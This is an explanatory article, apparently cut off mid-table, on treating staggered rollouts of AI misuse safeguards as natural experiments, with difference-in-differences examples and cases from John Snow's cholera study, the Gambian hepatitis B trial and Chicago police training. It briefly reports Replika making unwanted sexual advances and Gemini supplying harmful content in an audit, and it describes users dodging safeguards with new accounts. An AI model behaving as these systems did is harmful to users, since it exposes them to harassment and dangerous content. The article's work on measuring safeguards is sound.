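# Staggered rollouts of AI safety mitigations as natural experiments on misuse

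## What a staggered rollout can reveal about a safety mitigation

A safety mitigation, or safeguard, is a change an AI company makes to a deployed model, or to the product around it, to reduce harmful use. It may be a classifier (a program that screens requests or answers for forbidden content), a limit on who can use a feature, or an identity check. Misuse is use the provider prohibits because of the harm it does or enables, such as writing scam messages or making sexual images of a real person without consent. Companies often apply a new safeguard to some accounts, products or countries before others. During such a staggered rollout, some people use the model with the safeguard and others use it without.

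Suppose a company adds a safeguard for some users in March, and by May recorded misuse across the company has fallen by a third. Other events may have caused part of the fall. The security team may have closed a batch of accounts in April, a rival may have released a model with weaker limits, or a widely shared jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) may have stopped working. The company can't separate these effects using the overall trend alone. But users who did not yet have the safeguard were exposed to the same events, so the trend in their misuse is a clue to what would have happened without it.

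### Laboratory tests hold the attacker still

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, describes in its report on mitigations how developers usually test their safeguards. Developers measure how much harmful content a classifier catches and how many of its alarms are correct, pay outsiders who find working jailbreaks, and employ red teams, which attack the system as an adversary would. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results for each model with and without its safeguards, so that readers can see what the safeguards add.

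All of these tests measure how a system responds to attacks the tester chooses. In May and June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* put the same request to four consumer chatbots. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, and Anthropic's Claude refused every version. Across the audit's longer conversations, roughly one attack in three ended with harmful content. Using the same requests makes the products comparable, but it doesn't show how a safeguard changes people's behavior. Refused users might give up, keep rewording the request, or move to another product, and other people might never ask because a friend lost an account.

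The same limit applies to a more encouraging figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In developers' own tests, the success rate is falling for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. These tests count attacks that succeed within ten attempts. The testers chose that limit, and a real attacker may stop after one refusal or keep trying for a week. Bowen and colleagues add that because new jailbreaks keep appearing, tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause.

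Test conditions can also differ from deployment on purpose. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect adversaries to have, to keep the risk estimate conservative. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the results a poor forecast of how much misuse will occur through them. *Safety cases*, structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low, try to bridge this gap with a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for instance, uses the results of safeguard tests to estimate risk. The Frontier Model Forum says models of this type draw on experts' estimates of who the adversaries are and how much time they would invest. A staggered rollout might let developers measure attackers' behaviour instead of relying on those estimates.

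A safeguard can work as designed and still have little effect on misuse, as an early example from OpenAI shows. The company expected people to use GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the model's output. It is easy to confirm that a cap shortens output without a laboratory test. But *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot of long-form generation suggested such limits had little effect on policy violations, and that OpenAI came to think short posts might be the greater risk. OpenAI gave no figures and described its work on long-form text as involving a small number of customers, so the finding is weak as an estimate. The pilot still provided evidence about misuse that OpenAI could not have obtained by counting truncated outputs.

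### The missing comparison and a formula for it

The company wants to know the difference between how much misuse occurred among accounts with the safeguard and how much would have occurred among the same accounts, in the same weeks, without it. The second amount, which researchers call the counterfactual, can't be observed, so they use a comparison group to estimate it.

In a trial, the researcher decides who gets the measure, usually at random, whereas in a natural experiment someone else has already decided for their own reasons. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. One of its examples is Scotland's 2018 minimum price for alcohol. Researchers compared trends in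 alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those in England, which had no such policy.

A unit is whatever receives the measure at one time. In Scotland the unit was a country; in an AI rollout it may be an account, a group of linked accounts, a product or a country. If a country's regulator demands a safeguard and a million accounts there get it on the same morning, the researcher has only one treated unit.

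In the best natural experiments, allocation is close to random. An allocation is as-if random when nobody drew lots but the rollout order is still unrelated to how much misuse there would have been without the measure. Craig and colleagues place as-if random allocation at one end of a spectrum and warn that real allocations are rarely random. In *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) consider as-if randomness difficult, if not impossible, to prove, though researchers can gather evidence for it. The classic example is the comparison of London's water companies during a cholera epidemic.

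Where the groups differ from the start, a different assumption may be enough. Parallel trends means that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure. As *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains, this permits a bias in who gets treated, provided that the bias is equally large before and after. The treated accounts may be worse than the others, in other words, so long as they would have stayed worse by the same margin. On that assumption the researcher can use the difference-in-differences formula:

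**effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)**

A company might give a safeguard to half of its accounts and count how many accounts per 10,000 are flagged for misuse in the month before and the month after.

| Accounts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the safeguard in the second month | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Without the safeguard | 40 | 32 | −8 |

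The estimated effect of the safeguard is −20 − (−8) = −12. The figure for untreated accounts fell by 8 without it, so the figure for treated accounts would have fallen from 50 to 42 anyway, and the safeguard explains the further drop from 42 to 30. Comparing the treated accounts before and after would have given an estimate of −20, while comparing the two groups in the second month alone would have given −2.

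The algebra is short. Following *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), with slightly simpler symbols, let Y₀ and Y₁ be the outcomes before and after, let A = 1 mark the treated group and A = 0 the untreated, and let Y₁(1) and Y₁(0) be the later outcome with and without the measure. The target is the average effect on the treated, E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | A = 1]. Parallel trends fills in the unobserved part:

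E[Y₁(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₀ | A = 1] + E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 0]

Subtracting this from the treated group's observed later average, E[Y₁ | A = 1], gives the formula above. The derivation also holds only if the safeguard had not yet affected the "before" figures. If users heard about it in advance and changed their behaviour early, the baseline already contains part of the effect.

The estimate of 12 assumes that, without the mitigation, misuse would have fallen by the same amount in both groups. It might instead have fallen by the same proportion. Misuse fell by a fifth among the untreated accounts, and the same proportional fall would have taken the treated accounts from 50 to 40, reducing the estimated effect to 10. The table doesn't show which assumption is better, but counts from several earlier months might.

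Interference is a more serious problem. It occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. With AI accounts, the most obvious form is displacement, in which people who run into the safeguard open a second account that does not have it. Suppose 3 of the 32 flagged accounts in the untreated group arrived this way. Without them, that group would have fallen by 11, to 29. The same fall would have taken the treated group to 39 without the safeguard, so the safeguard's effect there is a reduction of 9, not 12. Because the two groups are equal in size, the 3 displaced accounts can be subtracted directly from that 9, which leaves a net reduction of 6, half of what the formula gave.

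### Who gets the safeguard first, and why

Companies can stagger a safeguard by time, place or account. In a rollout by time, the company adds the safeguard to accounts in waves, and the accounts still waiting serve as the comparison group. This comparison is short, and many start dates require more elaborate estimators than the two-by-two formula. A rollout by place, meaning by country or product, can preserve a comparison group for months, but it may offer only two or three units, each with its own laws, customers and news. A rollout by account allows a comparison of many units over the same dates, but users may be able to switch groups just by signing up with a new email address.

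The most useful rollout order for a researcher is one set by a random hash. A hash function turns each account's identifier into a number unrelated to its owner, and the company starts with, say, the accounts whose numbers fall in the lowest tenth. This is effectively a lottery, although a person with several accounts can have the mitigation on some before others.

Engineering convenience is a less helpful reason for staggering a rollout. A team may start with new accounts because they have no old conversations to convert, or with the website because the phone app needs a separate release. freeCodeCamp's *Why A/B Testing Breaks in AI Rollouts and How to Fix It*, a tutorial for data scientists on measuring whether an AI feature raises engagement, observes that in such launches the rollout schedule replaces random assignment. It offers difference-in-differences as the fix, but that method needs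 parallel trends, which convenience does not guarantee. New accounts include curious first-timers as well as banned offenders returning under another name, so there is little reason to expect their misuse to follow the same trend as that of five-year-old accounts.

Legal demands usually arrive when their effects are hard to measure. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) traces users' complaints that Replika, a companion chatbot, made unwanted sexual advances. Complaints in the app's reviews peaked just before the press began covering the subject, and during that coverage Italy's data protection agency prohibited Replika from using Italian users' personal data. The harm here came from the chatbot and not from its users, but the same difficulty applies to misuse. An order issued at the height of a scandal coincides with publicity and with anything the company is doing to repair its reputation,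 and complaints might have fallen from their peak anyway. Users in other countries are a useful comparison only if the scandal ran the same course there.

Another approach is to target the riskiest users. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of guidance for developers, explains that the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. This is reasonable enforcement but close to useless as a natural experiment, because the company selects organisations when their behaviour is at its worst. Some would have made fewer risky requests the following week anyway, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean, so a worthless safeguard would seem to have worked. Others are committed offenders whose misuse is increasing,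 which would make a good safeguard look bad.

The reason for the rollout order matters more than the stagger itself. The four counts in the table could come from any of these rollouts, and the formula would return 12 each time. If the rollout was targeted, the 12 might be entirely regression to the mean. If a genuine hash set the order, the main rival explanations would be chance, whose likely size the company can calculate, and interference. The counts also help check the company's description of the rollout, because with a million accounts in each group, a working hash would practically never produce starting rates as far apart as 50 and 40 per 10,000. A claim of as-if randomness rests on detailed knowledge of why and how units came to be in their groups, as De Vocht and colleagues point out, and a list of launch dates does not supply that knowledge.

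### Four things that "misuse" can mean

The outcome in the example was the number of flagged accounts. Other possible outcomes are attempts (prohibited requests), successful responses (prohibited requests that the model fulfilled), and real-world harm, such as money lost to a scam. A single safeguard can raise some of these while lowering others. A classifier that blocks answers reduces successful responses from its first day, almost by definition, but attempts may rise because refused users try again. Bans reduce the number of accounts involved, unless banned users replace them with new ones.

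Even when a rollout is randomised, researchers must choose which outcomes to measure. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The filter changed how much offensive content people saw but not how they behaved. Had the researchers counted only views, they would have reported a success. They also divided the 100,000 participants in the first trial by how often they visited, whether they had posted, and whether they had recently seen offensive comments, to check whether the filter had helped some groups and hurt others. They found no significant difference of that kind. Nextdoor's users were mostly not trying to evade the filter, so the trials bear on AI misuse only by analogy.

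Real-world harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to attribute to one safeguard. Investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reported that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, after Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned deepfakes of real people. Civitai's own records would show only that the models had disappeared from its site. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a measure closer to harm, an index of deepfake risk, and examines 22 laws, policies and declarations that might have affected it. The index fell by 1.78 standard deviations around a TikTok policy update in August 2020 and showed no significant change when the EU's AI Act entered into force. These results compare the periods before and after each event, so the TikTok figure also includes the effects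 of anything else that changed in the summer of 2020.

A provider can use its logs to count misuse attempts, the responses that assisted them, and the accounts involved. Labelling errors can distort these counts, and the errors may change when the safeguard is introduced. The logs seldom show what happened to victims.

### The state of the published evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the staggered rollout of a language model safeguard to estimate the safeguard's effect on misuse. Suitable methods already exist. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which presents a dataset of moderation actions on online platforms, describes a large literature that compares behaviour before and after an intervention, with difference-in-differences among the more rigorous methods. The nearest work on generative AI is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*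 (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which examined a US law and the closure of a website rather than a safeguard on a model. It found that sharing of the material went up.

Companies have the data needed for such a study but publish other things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, consists of case studies of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. Case studies help show how offenders work, but they do not provide a rate of misuse to compare with the rate in an untreated group. Some companies may well have made this comparison privately.

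The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" across real-world uses among the key challenges for policymakers. It notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring, and says that greater access to deployment data is relevant to the problem. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributed part of this uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics for how safeguards perform over time. The 2026 report also calls content filters "very effective" at reducing misuse risks. The two statements are compatible if "effective" refers to what filters block in tests, but harder to reconcile if it means that less misuse occurs.

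The AI rollouts examined below therefore come without estimates of their effect on misuse. An outsider can judge only what each rollout could show if a researcher with the logs made the comparison. That depends on who got the safeguard first, why the company chose that order, and how easily a determined user could get around the safeguard.

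## London water companies and hepatitis B vaccination in The Gambia

Public health researchers have long studied measures that reach some people before others. Two of their cases show what an outsider would want to know about an AI rollout. In London in 1854, neighbours got their water from different companies through an accident of business history, not random assignment. In The Gambia in the late 1980s, researchers randomised which areas would be first to give infants a new hepatitis B vaccine.

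### Two water companies in the same streets

John Snow, a London doctor, believed that people caught cholera by swallowing traces of earlier victims' excreta, often in drinking water. In the rival theories, the disease spread through the air. Snow could test his idea in South London, where two private companies, Lambeth and Southwark & Vauxhall, had competed for customers and ran pipes down the same streets. During the epidemic of 1849, both took their water from a stretch of the Thames that carried the city's sewage. In 1852 Lambeth moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the sewage. An Act of Parliament required such a move by 1855 (Coleman, 2022, *Methodology of Economics*), but Southwark & Vauxhall had not yet made it when cholera returned in 1853 and 1854.

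In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow argued that nobody could have designed a better test of the effect of the water on cholera. The companies' supply had divided some 300,000 people into two groups "without their choice" and mostly without their knowledge. Each company served rich and poor people in both large and small houses, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers.

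The owners or occupiers had chosen a company while the two were competing. But both companies' water was filthy then, so nobody could have picked Lambeth for its clean supply, which came later. Snow also presented the similarity between the two sets of customers as an observation about the neighbourhood, without a table of incomes or occupations.

To find out who had supplied each victim, Snow got the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went to the houses. Many tenants had no idea which company they used, because the landlord paid the bill. Snow took samples home and tested them for salt: Southwark & Vauxhall's water contained about 38 grains per gallon and Lambeth's about 1. A medical colleague covered the districts that only Southwark & Vauxhall served, though just for the first four weeks, and Snow estimated the split there for the next three. The results for those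 seven weeks were:

| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Southwark & Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

The death rate in houses supplied by Southwark & Vauxhall was more than eight times the rate in houses supplied by Lambeth. Snow printed a death rate of 59 for the rest of London, but his counts give 55.

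### How well Snow's comparison holds up

Snow knew how many houses each company supplied in total but not how many it supplied in the area both companies served, according to the historical companion *Overview of the topics covered documents numbered 14*. He therefore based the table on company-wide totals, which include districts that only Southwark & Vauxhall served. Coleman points out that if those districts were unhealthier for some other reason, the table would overstate the water's effect.

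The missing house counts came out in 1856, and Snow used them in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*. In the 21 subdistricts he had investigated himself, which included the whole mixed area, cholera killed 47.2 of every 10,000 Southwark & Vauxhall customers and 6.8 of every 10,000 Lambeth customers, a ratio of about seven. In the districts that Southwark & Vauxhall had almost to itself, the death rate among its customers was 58.7 per 10,000. Including these districts therefore exaggerated the effect, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

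The new counts also helped separate the effect of class from that of water. The riverside subdistrict of Waterloo, first part, was crowded and very poor, but it got most of its water from Lambeth and had few deaths. Clapham was "comparatively genteel", but it got its water from Southwark & Vauxhall and had many deaths.

Coleman also works through a second comparison, which uses the 1849 epidemic as the "before" period. In 1849, cholera killed 134.9 of every 10,000 people in the 12 subdistricts that only Southwark & Vauxhall supplied, and 130.1 in the 16 that both companies supplied. In 1854 the rates were 146.6 and 84.9. The difference-in-differences formula gives:

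(84.9 − 130.1) − (146.6 − 134.9) = −56.9 deaths per 10,000 people

This is a large effect, but Coleman finds it only marginally statistically significant. Nearly half a million people lived in the region, but the comparison has only 28 units, the subdistricts. Coleman gets a much clearer result by dividing the mixed subdistricts according to how much of their water came from Lambeth. In the four that got the most, the death rate fell from 138.8 to 47.2. In the other twelve, it fell from 127.6 to 95.6. A rival explanation would have to account for this difference as well as the overall drop.

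Coleman questions what each table can prove on its own. However, Coleman (2020), in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'*, concludes that the data support Snow's claim that water was the main cause of cholera. *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* defends the 1856 calculation against Koch and Denike, who accused Snow of conceptual mistakes. Coleman replies that they misread the historical record and altered the original data.

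The gap between the companies narrowed as the epidemic went on. The death rate among Southwark & Vauxhall's customers was about fourteen times as high as among Lambeth's in the first four weeks, nearly eight times as high in the next three, and about five times as high in the last ten. Snow attributed this to cholera also passing from person to person, and to people eating some meals away from home. Lambeth's customers were catching cholera from people without clean water, which made clean water look less effective than it would have been if everyone had had it. This is interference, but it works in the opposite direction to displacement, which makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

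The other complication was record-keeping. In its own inquiry, the General Board of Health matched the companies' lists of houses against the register of deaths and found a ratio of only three and a half to one. Snow, who was defending his own figures, blamed bad matches. Many houses had no number, and poor families often gave the registrar a wrong one. Since most deaths were in Southwark & Vauxhall houses, most errors wrongly assigned a death to Lambeth. The same thing can happen when an AI company links flagged requests to the wrong accounts. Even random errors will shift cases from the group with more misuse to the group with less, and shrink the apparent effect.

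### A vaccine introduced area by area

The hepatitis B virus can cause a lasting liver infection in early childhood and cancer decades later. A vaccine became available in the early 1980s, but nobody knew how long its protection would last or whether it would prevent liver cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) gives these unknowns as the reason for the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study. Cost also limited early use of the vaccine. Introducing it in phases let The Gambia start before it could vaccinate every infant, and infants in the areas still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

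*Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B* (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that divided The Gambia into 40 areas, which started vaccinating at different times between 1986 and 1990. The study randomised 124,577 infants by area of birth and allocated 58,803 of them to the vaccine. A family's wealth or enthusiasm for vaccines therefore did not decide which group its child was in. When recruitment ended in February 1990, the national programme began offering the vaccine to all infants.

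In 2007 and 2008, Peto and colleagues tested young adults born during the study. Among those with full vaccination records, 2 of 255 (0.8%) had a current infection, compared with 59 of 475 (12.4%) among the unvaccinated. This implies that the vaccine prevented 94% of current infections, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 99%. It was less effective at preventing any infection at all, as 27% of the vaccinated group had been infected at some point, compared with 56% of the unvaccinated.

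The 94% figure depends on more than the lottery. The survey reached 2,670 people, but the researchers could reliably link only 28% of them to their infant records. They also compared vaccinated with unvaccinated individuals, not early areas with late ones, and their statistics ignored the clustering of people within areas. Peto and colleagues argue that the lost records are unlikely to have biased the result, since people generally did not know whether they had been vaccinated or infected. Earlier surveys of the same cohort, at about ages 4, 9 and 15, had found efficacy of 94% to 97%. These weaknesses hardly matter when the effect is this large and consistent, but they would matter a great deal for a safeguard that cut misuse by a tenth.

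The vaccine also seemed to protect children who had not received it. The researchers estimated that about 350 of the 3,506 children born after 1997 had missed some or all of their doses. At the old infection rates, about 35 of them would have been infected, but the survey found 9 infections in the whole sample.

The study was set up to measure the effect on liver cancer, and that has taken much longer. The Gambia established a national cancer registry for this purpose in 1986 (Bah, Carrieri and colleagues, 2013, *20-Years of Population-Based Cancer Registration in Hepatitis B and Liver Cancer Prevention*). Whittle's slides about the study, *Assessment of initial hypotheses and prospects for evaluation of protective effectiveness*, schedule intensive surveillance from 2010 to 2035 and give the number of cancers needed as 35. According to the 2022 review *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination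 on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, statistically significant differences were expected from 2017 onwards, but the outcomes were "yet to be reported". No result appears to have come out since. Evidence from elsewhere is encouraging. *Global impact of hepatitis B vaccination on the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2026), which pools studies from around the world, found that vaccination was associated with a 65–67% lower risk of the cancer.

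The Gambian researchers can wait because their comparison group has lasted. The vaccine is for infants, so a child born in 1987 in an area the vaccine had not yet reached stayed in the unvaccinated group when the programme went national. An AI company loses its comparison group on the day the last accounts get the safeguard. If harm to victims takes months to surface and the rollout takes three weeks, the company will have to rely on an earlier outcome, such as flagged requests, as the Gambian researchers have so far relied on infection.

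### Why calendar time has to be in the model

The stepped-wedge trial got its name from the Gambia study. In this design, groups cross from control to treatment in waves, usually in random order, until all are treated. On a chart with one row per group and one column per period, the treated cells form a staircase. Below is an invented example with three areas. The numbers are infections per 100 children, and bold marks the periods with the vaccine.

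| Area | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 12 | **10** | **8** | **6** |
| B | 12 | 10 | **8** | **6** |
| C | 12 | 10 | 8 | **6** |

The vaccine in this example has no effect. Infections fall by 2 per period in every area, with or without it. But the treated cells (in bold) average 7.3 infections and the others 10.7, so a researcher who pooled the periods would conclude that the vaccine had prevented almost a third of infections. This happens because treated cells come later, on average, than untreated ones, and randomising the order of the areas does not change that. Comparing areas within the same period correctly gives an effect of zero.

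The Gambia had trends of this kind. About 3% of Gambians born around the middle of the twentieth century had chronic hepatitis C, a different virus that also causes liver cancer, compared with 0.5% of the young adults in Peto and colleagues' survey. The older group may have been infected through unsterile injections. Researchers who compared liver cancer rates before and after 1986 could therefore credit the hepatitis B vaccine with a decline that came from cleaner needles.

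The standard model for these trials, which Hussey and Hughes set out in 2007, deals with the problem by giving each period its own term:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is the outcome in area i during period j, and μ is the overall average. αᵢ accounts for area i always being better or worse than the rest, and βⱼ for anything that affects all areas in period j. X is 0 before an area gets the measure and 1 afterwards, θ is the effect of the measure, and e is the remaining noise. In the invented example, the β terms account for the whole decline, and the estimate of θ is zero.

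The model still assumes parallel trends, meaning that each period's events shift every area by the same amount. It also assumes that the effect is the same in every wave and does not change over time, though newer estimators for staggered start dates can relax this. In the Gambian survey, the equivalent of calendar time was year of birth. Everyone gave blood in 2007 or 2008, so adjusting for age largely adjusted for year of birth, and this did not change the estimate.

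### The case against stepped-wedge trials

Supporters of the stepped wedge design often defend it on the grounds that everyone eventually gets a measure that is probably beneficial. *Use of the stepped wedge design cannot be recommended*, a 2012 commentary by Kotz, Spigt and colleagues, argues that an ordinary cluster trial can also give everyone the measure. Researchers give it to a randomly chosen half of the areas, compare them with the other half, and then give it to the rest. This takes less time and fewer rounds of measurement, and because the two halves are compared over the same period, the result depends much less on modelling the trend correctly.

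Mdege and colleagues replied that the alternative is sometimes no randomised trial. A health ministry that has already decided on a phased launch may let researchers draw lots for the order but refuse to withhold the programme from half of the country. Kotz and colleagues answered that researchers should persuade policymakers to run the ordinary trial. Supporters also say that a stepped wedge can need fewer participants, because each area serves as a control for itself and for the others. Hemming and Girling (2013) cautioned that this is not always so.

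Kotz and colleagues have the stronger argument for AI safeguards. A vaccination programme has to train staff and deliver supplies area by area, but a company can switch on a classifier for half of its accounts at once. It may still want a small first wave, in case the classifier blocks legitimate users. If it is acceptable to make some accounts wait, the company could then expand to half of them, hold there for a fixed period and release the safeguard to everyone. If the company insists on ten waves for engineering reasons, randomising their order takes little extra effort, and Mdege and colleagues' reply applies.

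### Four tests for a deployment log

Researchers disagree about how much randomness a natural experiment needs. The UK Medical Research Council's 2012 guidance, *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, and its 2025 successor by Craig and colleagues use similarly broad definitions. Thad Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012) reserves the term for cases where the allocation was random or as-if random. De Vocht and colleagues suggest describing the ideal randomised trial, known as the target trial, and checking how far events departed from it. Most staged AI launches would meet the Medical Research Council's definition, but few would meet Dunning's without further evidence, which four tests can help supply.

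**Is it known how the order was set?** In London, the order came from an Act of Parliament and from one company finishing its new works sooner. With a deployment log, the test is whether an analyst can reproduce every account's start date from the written rule. If the AI company says it used a hash, the analyst can rerun it and look at the accounts that do not match. A sales manager may have got a large customer exempted, or the security team may have moved some suspicious accounts to the front. A few such exceptions could contain much of the misuse.

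To judge whether anyone could choose or foresee their group, Dunning asks about the information, incentives and capacity of both the people who receive a measure and the officials who assign it. Most of Snow's households lacked the information because they did not know which company supplied their water. A scammer whose requests a new classifier keeps refusing has all three. The scammer can tell from the refusals that there is a safeguard, has a reason to avoid it, and may need only a second email address to do so. An analyst should therefore check whether sign-ups, or moves between products and countries, rose in the untreated group after the first wave. If the company announced the safeguard in advance, the analyst should examine the weeks between the announcement and the launch separately. The analyst should also ask whether the employees who set the rollout order had seen the misuse counts.

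In 1849, when both companies supplied water contaminated with sewage, death rates in the two sets of subdistricts were within 4% of each other. This is better evidence that the groups were alike than similar rents or occupations would have been, because it shows how both fared in an actual epidemic. The closest equivalent in an AI usage log is an earlier wave of misuse, such as the spread of a popular jailbreak, that reached both groups before either had the safeguard. Analysts can also compare account age, country, payment and volume of use. With millions of accounts, even trivial differences will be statistically significant, so analysts should look at the size of the differences. The groups could still differ in something the log doesn't record, such as users' intentions.

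A staggered rollout can mislead if something else changed on the same schedule. Lambeth's customers shared their streets, sewers and air with their neighbours, so it is hard to think of another change that could have reached only their houses. Software companies, however, often bundle several changes into one release, so the analyst needs a list of every new model version, price change and reporting tool that reached accounts in the same order as the safeguard. The most troublesome is a change to the system that detects misuse. If a new classifier both blocks requests and counts them, the measurement changes on the same day as the treatment. One check is to track something the safeguard should not affect. In The Gambia, this could be hepatitis C, since the vaccine does not protect against it. For a filter on sexual images, it could be the rate of spam, as counted by a detector that did not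 change. If spam falls by the same proportion as sexual images in the same accounts, the filter is probably not the cause of the fall in sexual images.

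## Police training in Chicago and the statistics of staggered starts

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began training its officers in procedural justice. The course usually took one day and taught officers to treat people with respect, stay neutral and be open about how they use their authority. Officers attended in groups over several years, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. This rollout looks more like a staged AI launch than the London or Gambian cases do, because it involved thousands of individual officers, dozens of start dates and outcomes taken from the department's own records. The first published analysis contained an error, and correcting it changed the conclusion.

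### The study and its correction

Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020) evaluated the programme in *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers*. According to Northwestern University's announcement, *Police training reduced complaints and use of force against civilians* (2020), the study covered more than 8,000 officers and a rollout from January 2012 to March 2016. In a single model, the researchers compared trained officers with their own earlier records and with officers who had not yet taken the course in the same period. Data on force came from the forms that officers must complete for anything from a wristlock to firing a gun.

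The researchers reported about 10% fewer complaints and 6% less use of force in the two years after training. They estimated that trained officers used force 500 fewer times between 2011 and 2016. Fewer complaints also proved valid or ended in a payout from the city.

The economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna reanalysed the data while developing a method for staggered rollouts. They explain in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) that the original analysis did not adjust for the different sizes of the groups trained in different months. Without that adjustment, group totals can change by different amounts even when individuals change in the same way. Chicago officers averaged about 0.05 complaints a month, so a group of 500 would receive about 25 and a group of 50 about 2.5. If complaints fell by a tenth across the whole force, the larger group's total would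 drop by 2.5 and the smaller group's by 0.25. A difference-in-differences calculation on the totals would treat the difference between those drops as an effect of training.

Roth and Sant'Anna then worked with the original authors on a correction, *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021). They found "suggestive evidence" that training reduced the use of force, and no statistically significant evidence that it reduced complaints. Most estimates were still negative and large enough to matter, but the confidence intervals typically included zero or very small effects.

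The table shows Roth and Sant'Anna's later estimates for 5,537 officers over 72 months, as percentages of the average in the year before the pilot programme. The middle column uses the method from the correction. The right-hand column uses their own, more precise method, which relies on random start dates.

| Outcome | Method from the correction (95% interval) | Method for random start dates (95% interval) |
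|---|---:|---:|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) |
| Sustained complaints | +2% (−75% to +79%) | −15% (−33% to +2%) |
| Use of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

The officers and the period differ from those in the original study, so these percentages are not directly comparable with its 10% and 6%. More importantly, the intervals are wide. Under the correction's method, the data were compatible with both a one-third reduction in complaints and no reduction. The evidence on force is stronger, but both intervals for force only narrowly exclude zero.

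The correction weakens the case for Chicago's short course more than the case for procedural justice training in general. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of intensive training in several cities, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They found that the training made officers behave more fairly and reduced arrests and crime at the high-crime places in the trial.

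### How random the order was

Chicago assigned training dates at random, which few companies or governments do when they phase something in. But officers could volunteer to train before their assigned date, and Roth and Sant'Anna say this was a particular concern towards the end of the programme. The data include the date each officer trained but not who volunteered. If the volunteers were already becoming less inclined to use force, researchers would attribute to the course a change that was happening anyway.

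An AI company can avoid this problem by logging both the wave that the hash assigned to each account and the day the account got the safeguard. Analysts can then compare accounts by assigned wave, which preserves the randomization even if some accounts got the safeguard earlier than assigned.

Roth and Sant'Anna left out officers in the pilot programme and in special units, who trained in large batches outside the lottery. When they put these officers back in, use of force before training differed between groups trained at different times (p = 0.02). Without these officers, there was no significant imbalance in complaints or use of force before training, though one of two tests on officers' year of birth did show an imbalance (also p = 0.02).

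Roth and Sant'Anna also repeated the analysis without anyone who trained in the final year, the year in which they suspected more officers had departed from their assigned dates. The estimated reduction in force shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This smaller sample had its own imbalance in earlier use of force (p = 0.01), which could mean the department had departed from the lottery in some other way, but could also be due to chance, given how many tests they ran. They advise caution, and the finding on force looks fragile.

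Later descriptions can make the lottery sound more even than it was. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions*, describe a design that spread officers equally over 72 months. Roth and Sant'Anna's data have only 47 start dates, beginning in month 17, with groups of 3 to 575 officers.

*Fit CATE Once* (2026) presents a new kind of randomisation test and applies it using the actual group sizes, with random timing as a working assumption. The test finds evidence of an effect among White officers on sustained or settled complaints (p = 0.003) and on use of force (p = 0.015). Because the tests covered several groups of officers and three outcomes, these two results are better treated as a hypothesis for the next study than as grounds for reinstating the original finding.

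### When the control group has already had the treatment

The mistake over group sizes was particular to the Chicago study, but a more general problem affects the regression that researchers have long used for staggered rollouts. Economists call this regression two-way fixed effects because, like Hussey and Hughes's model, it has a term for each unit and a term for each period. It has only one term for the effect of the measure. The invented example below shows monthly incidents in two equal-sized groups of accounts. The months after each group got a safeguard are in bold.

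| Accounts | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 100 | **90** | **70** |
| Late | 100 | 100 | **90** |

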